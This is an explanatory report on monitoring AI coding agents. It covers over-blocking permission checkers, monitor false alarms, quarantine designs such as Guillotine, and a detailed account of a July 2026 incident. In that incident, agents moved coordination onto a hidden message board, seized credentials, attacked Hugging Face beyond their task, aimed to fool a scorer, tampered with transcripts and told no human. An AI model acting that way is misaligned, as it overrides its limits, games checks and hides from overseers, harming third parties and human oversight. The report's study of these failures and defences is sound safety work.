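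In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by running the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files as well as the user's, and the checker approved. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit.

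| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so in a sense the checkers would have had to guess it. Stronger models didn't help. When Yang and colleagues used them as checkers, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more bad actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict at the second stage, which the product treats as a block. Claude Code also blocked far more harmless actions.

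The checkers did much better when the researchers added a sentence to each request saying which part of the system, whose property and which project the agent could change. Their miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and they blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

This is a best case, since the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, and a real user may not think of the right limit. The agents also had no reason to want more access than the tasks allowed. But over-eagerness and honest mistakes caused most of the examples in Anthropic's records, and the remedy takes almost no effort. The retailer could add one line to its instructions: "Read only the sales tables, use only your own login, and ask if anything is missing."

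### A million actions a day

A reviewing program can handle far more actions than a person, but its false alarms grow with the workload. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them bad. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce:

- 10 × 0.9 = 9 real alarms;
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Fewer than one in 100 of the roughly 1,009 alarms would be real. If each alarm took five minutes to investigate, the company would need more than ten full-time investigators, who would be in the same position as Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts.

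The company could add a second check that examines only the actions the first one flags. Suppose it also detects 90% of bad actions, but has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, about eight of the nine real alarms and ten of the 1,000 false ones will remain. One person could investigate those 18 alarms in an hour and a half, but the system would miss about two bad actions a day instead of one.

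The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for the Claude Code classifier, which would produce about 4,000 false alarms in a million actions. No team could investigate that many every day, but most never reach a person. The classifier blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do its work. Many more false alarms are therefore acceptable when the response is to block a single action than when it is to wake someone up or shut down a server.

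### Why the second check is rarely independent

The improvement from 1,000 false alarms to ten depends on the two checks' errors being independent. Suppose any checker would flag 50 of the first monitor's false alarms, because the log doesn't include the fact that makes the action harmless. The second check will flag all 50, along with about ten of the other 950, so the staff will get about 60 false alarms a day instead of ten.

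When either of two checks can block an action on its own, the second adds nothing if it misses the same bad actions as the first.

The two stages of Claude Code's classifier aren't independent. Anthropic designed the second to reread the same material, with only the final instruction changed to ask for careful reasoning. This removes many hasty mistakes, but neither stage can supply a missing fact. For the 132 actions that broke unwritten rules, adding more checkers likewise wouldn't have supplied the missing information.

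Copies of the same model also make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of a model interpret a teammate's behaviour in a cooperative task. With Claude models, all three copies were wrong together between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. If each copy were wrong 10% of the time, independent errors would make all three wrong in one case in 1,000. At the measured ratios, all three would be wrong in between one case in 210 and one in 54. Most of the excess arose because some cases were hard for every model, so using different models would remove only part of it.

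Buying the second monitor from another company helps less than one might expect, because models from different companies can make the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. AI companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. There is also evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. The paper recommends measuring how often two monitors fail together, and measuring it again whenever either model changes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that a method that looks for contradictions in models' answers can't detect an error that they all make consistently.

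Even a person and a program may miss some of the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it missed. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

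A simple program that looks for new database accounts would be more independent of a language model because it doesn't rely on the agent's log.

### From antivirus software to AI

When an alarm might be real, staff need a response that stops the danger without doing too much harm if the alarm is false. Antivirus programs have long used quarantine for this. They move a suspicious file to a protected folder, where it can't run, but don't delete it. The user can then restore the file if it turns out to be harmless, and specialists can still examine it if it doesn't.

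An AI agent is harder to quarantine than a file because its parts are in several places. They include a running process, network connections, credentials, and a model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) may be on many machines.

| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the run | The agent's next action | Programs it has started on other machines |
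| Cutting network access | More data leaving, new instructions arriving | Data that has already left |
| Revoking credentials | Further logins with them | Accounts and keys the agent created with them |
| Sealing the weights | New runs of that model | Copies outside the operators' storage |
| Isolating the hardware | Activity on or through those machines | Activity on any other machine |

Pausing the run and cutting its connections should usually come first, because both are quick and easy to reverse. The retailer could do both within seconds if its monitor could trigger them. The retailer would then change the copied password and look for new accounts. It couldn't seal the weights, because they belong to the company that supplies the model.

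OpenAI used most of these measures after the July 2026 breakout. Its staff began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and stopped the test runs shortly afterwards. Early on 20 July, they disabled 311 storage areas the agents had been using to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. The same day, they found stolen credentials that connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. They initially blocked all outgoing network traffic from the affected type of workload. By 23 July, they reported having shut down every workload using the family of research models involved and locked down the weights. Six days later, they found another version of the model still running.

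A company that trains AI may have hundreds of saved versions of a model, and it can't quarantine a version it has lost track of. An up-to-date list of versions and where each one is running may be as useful in an emergency as a better monitor.

### Guillotine

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes building quarantine into the computer itself. The design is a hypervisor, a layer of software and hardware that controls what another system can do. Cloud companies use ordinary hypervisors to keep customers' programs apart, but those programs usually share processors with the hypervisor, which can leak information about how the hypervisor works. Guillotine gives the AI model its own processor cores, with no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can freeze the model, read its memory and run it one step at a time. Everything the model sends or receives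 must pass through the hypervisor.

The design has six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model works normally under supervision.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts what the model can send or receive, or records more of it.
3. Severed: the model can't communicate with any outside device, but stays switched on so that staff can examine it.
4. Offline: the processors lose power, and the system physically disconnects their cables.
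5. Decapitation: the system damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or other physical means destroy the equipment.

"Severed" is the isolation level closest to antivirus quarantine, since it stops the model from acting and preserves the evidence. Seven administrators control the isolation levels. Any three can tighten isolation, but loosening it takes five. The software can also tighten isolation by itself, but can't loosen it. If the hypervisor and the administrators' control console lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

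These voting rules also offer some protection against manipulation, because an AI would have to win over five administrators either to loosen its isolation or to prevent the others from tightening it. If it had an independent 10% chance of persuading each administrator, it would succeed about once in 5,700 attempts. As with monitors, the chance would be higher if one argument worked on several people.

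It is sensible to require more agreement to end a quarantine than to begin one. On 5 July, OpenAI found signs of a break-in on an internal server, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It would not understand what was happening for another two weeks, but it rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

Mickens and colleagues describe a design for Guillotine but no working system, and the design would need specially made chips. It also depends on a separate detector to decide when the model is misbehaving, which they only sketch. Guillotine would therefore make it easier to act on a monitor's alarms, but would not make them more accurate. With 18 alarms a day, ten of them false, a company could move a model to "severed" and examine it each time. Destroying the cables each time would be impractical, so the harshest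 levels would need much stronger evidence than a monitor's alarm.

### What quarantine can't undo

Quarantine only affects what the operators still control. They can pause an agent that has copied a password, but the password stays valid until somebody changes it. If the agent has already used the password, the operators also have to find everything it did while logged in, because any account it created or setting it changed will remain after they pause the agent and change the password.

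On 19 July, agents at OpenAI running on a different internal model found a secret key that earlier agents had left in storage. The key could produce valid new administrator credentials, so the later agents regained administrator access without repeating the original break-in. Ending the earlier runs would not have prevented this. Staff had to replace the key and rebuild the systems that trusted it.

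Short-lived credentials reduce the problem. If the retailer's agent used a login that expired after an hour, a stolen copy would become useless even if nobody noticed the theft. The agent could still do a lot in that hour, including creating longer-lasting credentials, which the retailer would also have to forbid.

If the agent has sent customer records to an outside address, the retailer can warn its customers and ask the recipient to delete the records, but it can't make sure that no copy remains.

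A copy of the agent running elsewhere is the hardest case, and the difficulty depends on where its model runs. If the copy still sends requests over the internet to the original company's model, the company can cut off its account. If the copy has taken the weights, or uses a model that anyone can download, the company can't cut it off directly. It would have to find the machine and persuade the machine's owner, or a court, to shut the copy down.

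## What happened when agents broke out in July 2026?

The breakout at OpenAI is the closest the proposal has come to a real test. Agents gained access that nobody had given them, simple monitors raised alarms, and people had to decide how to respond to each alarm. The agents still broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI didn't find out for more than a week.

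At the time, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use security flaws. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. To contain the models, OpenAI relied on a sandbox with no direct internet connection.

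In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and the safety group Redwood Research. They found about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

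The tasks contributed to the trouble because they included 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. OpenAI found that these made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. An agent that has a large budget and never gives up on an impossible task has little left to try except cheating.

### The warnings

The trouble began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent was given a task that needed files from the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried to get access and failed, but found it could leave files on a server that OpenAI's agents shared for downloading software. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, and soon the agents were using the server as a message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they already had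 permission to use the server, so they could start the board without breaking in.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was going on. The table shows when each warning came, relative to when the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems, at 04:38 on 11 July (all times are UTC).

| Date | What gave the warning | What people did | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Staff saw the message board and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action | 46 days before the breach |
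| 27 June | Security alarm about a port sweep | Traced it to a test and let the test run | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Alert after the shared server failed | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July | 5 days before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected | 5 days after |
| 19 July | Security alarm about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests the same day | 8 days after |

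The warning in May came at the best time to act, because the research model behind most of the later attack didn't exist yet. Its training started on 11 June, according to a timeline that the blogger Simon Willison compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI had still not closed off the message board or the agents' route to the internet, so the model could practise using them during training. When a task was broken, agents sometimes earned a reward for getting around the problem by using systems they weren't supposed to touch. OpenAI later found that such probing became more common during one training run.

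The first automatic alarm came on 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator rights on the shared server. A security program correctly detected a port sweep, in which one machine tries to connect to many others to see which respond. Detecting a sweep doesn't require understanding an agent's task or motives. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

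OpenAI hasn't explained that advice. A likely reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, where an alarm about hacking can look like a sign that everything is working. The retailer's staff could make the same mistake if they asked an agent to tidy up user accounts and then got an alert about changes to user accounts.

The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July, which led staff to discover the break-in and rebuild the server. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The repair wiped the message board and closed the flaw the agents had been using, but it did not address the agents' behaviour. Incident-response leaders didn't know about the board or realise how much it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and on-call staff in June. Agents started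 a new board on 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

### The breach and the delays

On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and posted them for the other agents. Agents got their first internal data from Hugging Face the next morning, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands on one of its servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access across several groups of machines. In all, they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code.

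An unexplained stoppage and Hugging Face's staff did more to limit the attack than any safeguard at OpenAI. OpenAI reports no alarm during any of this, and its monitors did nothing to stop it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but don't know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

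On 19 July, when agents were already attacking OpenAI's own systems, a security program detected unusual activity by accounts connected with the shared server. OpenAI says that this activity played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. Staff linked the two only the next day, through the stolen credentials. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data.

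The delays add up as follows:

- from the first sighting by staff to the first attempt to stop the tests, about 54 days;
- from the port-sweep alarm to the same point, 22 days;
- from the first loss of Hugging Face's data to the next alarm at OpenAI, 8 days and 7 hours;
- from that alarm to the first attempt to stop the tests, 5 hours and 34 minutes.

During the last and shortest delay, while staff were investigating, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had just raised the alarm. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but doing so could have made the agents much harder to detect.

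In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. That judgment is hard to dispute for the week of the breach. In June and early July, though, programs that used little compute and had no information about the agents' reasoning raised alarms early enough that the breach could have been prevented. Because of how people interpreted those alarms, they either did nothing or made repairs that were too narrow.

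### What the agents were after

Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the new board to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack got going, more than 90% quickly joined.

The agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task within hours of starting the board, so early news reports were wrong to say that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. But they thought an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed.

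The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and sorted the reasons the agents gave in their chains of thought. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or reach it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
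| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

An AI model did the sorting and nobody checked it closely, so the exact numbers may be wrong. But the third row is one of the clearest recorded cases of capability-seeking. Agents often didn't know exactly how access to Hugging Face would help with their own tasks. They wanted it because it might be useful to somebody, which is very close to Omohundro's argument that more resources help with almost any goal.

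The agents' behavior fits the other half of Omohundro's argument, about self-preservation, much less well. His chess robot tries to stay switched on, but some of these agents took risks that ended their own runs to find out something for the group. Recruiter agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated because it would lose its chance at its own task, but then agreed. A monitor that checked only for self-protection would have missed this.

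The agents also divided up the work, which makes them harder to catch with a monitor that judges each agent separately. One agent could find a password, a second could test it and a third could use it. The retailer would have the same problem if it ran several agents, since all of them would have permission to write to the shared folder. Two agents could pass passwords there without connecting to any forbidden address. To catch them, the retailer would need a rule about what the folder may contain, or a monitor that compares both agents' logs.

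### Permission from other agents

As the group grew, agents began to ask one another for permission. They had words for holding an action, vetoing it or letting it go ahead. One agent concluded that it could try some cloud credentials because no other agent had put them on hold. Another announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically, so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published the keys for this, but one seems to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature. Checking would have made little difference to Hugging Face, because a valid signature proves only which agent sent an instruction, and none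 of the agents had the authority to approve an attack on another company.

Most agents seem to have understood that the attack was outside their task. The ExploitGym instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the attack was part of its task. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

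A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete any of Hugging Face's machines, although it went on using stolen credentials. A third proposed to the group that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. The veto shows that the agents' training against some kinds of misconduct still had an effect, even during a break-in.

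None of the agents told a human, so a company relying on its agents to report one another would have heard nothing. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered it, and their reasons for not doing so included having no user to notify and thinking it wasn't their task. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. Giving agents an obvious way to contact staff might help, since a few said they didn't have one, but those agents hadn't looked for one.

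### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood sent three people, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they saw was from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how well the safeguards performed and how staff responded. There is therefore no independent account of the decision on 27 June or of the hours after the alarm on 19 July. Most of the delays listed above are based on OpenAI's own timeline.

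On their first two visits, the investigators received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. After they pointed this out, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set, which they estimate covers a little over 90% of activity on the board. Their final figures are therefore more trustworthy than their early ones, and investigations that end after the first visit may miss much of what happened.

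They could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

That analysis depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. In one case, an agent had tried to slip a malicious change into Hugging Face's code under a deceptive description, and Sol's account made neither the malice nor the deception clear. When the researchers asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the message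 board.

### Would reading the agents' reasoning have stopped them?

OpenAI says the monitor it now uses to read agents' chains of thought would have caught the first relevant activity and paged security staff more than a day before the breach. The monitor wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI had used monitors of this kind mainly on its internal coding agents, and much less on research work. If the claim is right, staff would have been paged before 04:38 on 10 July, when the new message board was less than two days old.

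This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating, breaking into systems and deceiving the scorer. Even those that wanted to disguise their actions showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Any monitor that could follow the text should have found plenty to report.

Still, OpenAI is judging the monitor on the incident that led it to revise and expand its monitoring. The company also says hindsight helped it find similar behaviour in old transcripts, though it doesn't say how much of that work went into the live monitor. A fairer test would use a different incident, preferably one the monitor's developers hadn't studied.

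The claim also doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a hacking test because honest agents constantly write about breaking into things. Tens of thousands of agents were running. If there were 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would have paged the staff 20 times for nothing, and they might have taken the real alarm for another false one. A page also doesn't stop anything by itself, and on 27 June the staff had two weeks' warning.

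### Could the monitor have trusted the record?

Some of the agents tampered with the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, with passages that showed an agent doing one thing when it had done another. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

These two findings are hard to reconcile. The investigators believed they were reading the genuine record, not one of the local copies that agents could edit. Perhaps OpenAI's monitors read a different log, or perhaps OpenAI means that its log faithfully recorded what the sandbox returned, even when that was false. Neither report resolves the question, because they came out on the same day and the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's before they published.

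The damage in July was probably small. All the false passages the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, and the agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely considered fooling people. The investigators found no case in which an agent succeeded in changing earlier parts of the genuine record, although many aimed to. But careful tampering would be harder to find, and the investigators couldn't rule it out.

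This is a reason to keep some very simple monitors even if a more capable one reads the agent's reasoning. A network monitor on a separate machine records a connection whatever the agent's transcript contains. If the retailer's gateway recorded a connection that didn't appear in the agent's log, the staff would know something was wrong without having to decide which record was right.

### New rules for stopping a test

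After the incident, OpenAI planned to extend reasoning monitors to all work in which a model has access to tools, including training and testing. The company wants a notification sent within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most serious alarms page staff at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

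Under the rule, a test should now stop after an alarm unless somebody can show that the alarm is false, whereas in June it kept running unless somebody saw a good enough reason to stop it. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the agents were moving around the network, so under this rule they should have paused the test. Pausing a test also disrupts less than shutting down a service that customers depend on, so OpenAI can tolerate quite a few false alarms.

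If both steps took the full 30 minutes, agents would have an hour before anyone stopped them. On 11 July, that would have been too long to protect Hugging Face's first credentials, which were on the message board 26 minutes after the agents first obtained the company's data. But the agents took eleven and a half hours to start running commands on Hugging Face's servers, so stopping them within an hour would have prevented that. Protecting the credentials would have required an earlier alarm or a program that blocked the agents without waiting for a person.

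OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond. This wouldn't help when staff respond promptly but misjudge the alarm. OpenAI also plans to add decoys and a way for responders to stop every test of a certain type at once.

OpenAI placed tighter restrictions on the research model. It locked down the weights and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. Locking down the weights makes it much less likely that somebody will run the model again by mistake, but it also prevents outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same thing under different conditions, which would be very useful to know. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reconsidered its safety practices.

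In October, OpenAI described wider monitoring that covers the kind of work that had no monitors in July, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The research model was about the same size as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so a similar model might fall below that threshold. METR tested the monitoring system as it stood in late July and reported in October that it had gaps.

### An ordinary failure or a warning?

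Parts of this story were familiar to many security engineers. Two days after OpenAI announced what had happened, Hamiel's *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026) urged people to keep it in perspective. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* drew lessons that would apply to any intruder. One was that containers, which are commonly used to isolate programs from one another, don't really contain them.

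There is a good case that this was an ordinary failure of containment. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials and connected their sandboxes to a shared server that had a route to the outside. It assigned tasks that the agents couldn't do, though they had been trained never to give up, and ran them without the safeguards that its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software for customers could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. A test machine connected to nothing else would have contained these agents whatever their goals, although it would have been less convenient for the researchers.

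Others thought this calm was misplaced. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied, and described it as the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of agents planning and carrying out such an attack. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called it "an unprecedented event". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences.

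Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, took the most alarming view. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, but found hundreds working together on projects that outlasted any single agent. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra said that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, this felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

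The takeover Cotra envisions would begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and disable the systems meant to find it. They would then recruit newer and more capable models, while the company handed over more and more of its work to them. Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be capable of the first step by about early 2027. Since later agents may be better at hiding what they do, Cotra isn't sure people will get another warning this clear.

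"More than half the distance" is an impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and they made little effort to hide from people. The published accounts don't indicate that they tried to copy their own weights. They ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could have stopped them at any time. In that sense they hadn't fully escaped, but being able to stop them was of little use to people who didn't know what was happening, and nobody can undo the copying of Hugging Face's data.

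The containment argument explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack they knew was out of bounds, or why none of them told anyone. Better isolation would probably have prevented this incident, but it would help less against the agents Cotra is worried about, because they would already have legitimate access to the company's systems as part of their work.

Agents that were trying to stay hidden would be harder for simple monitors to catch. The agents in June and July swept the network, overloaded a server until it failed and used accounts in ways that looked strange. Agents trying to hide would have good reason to avoid all three.
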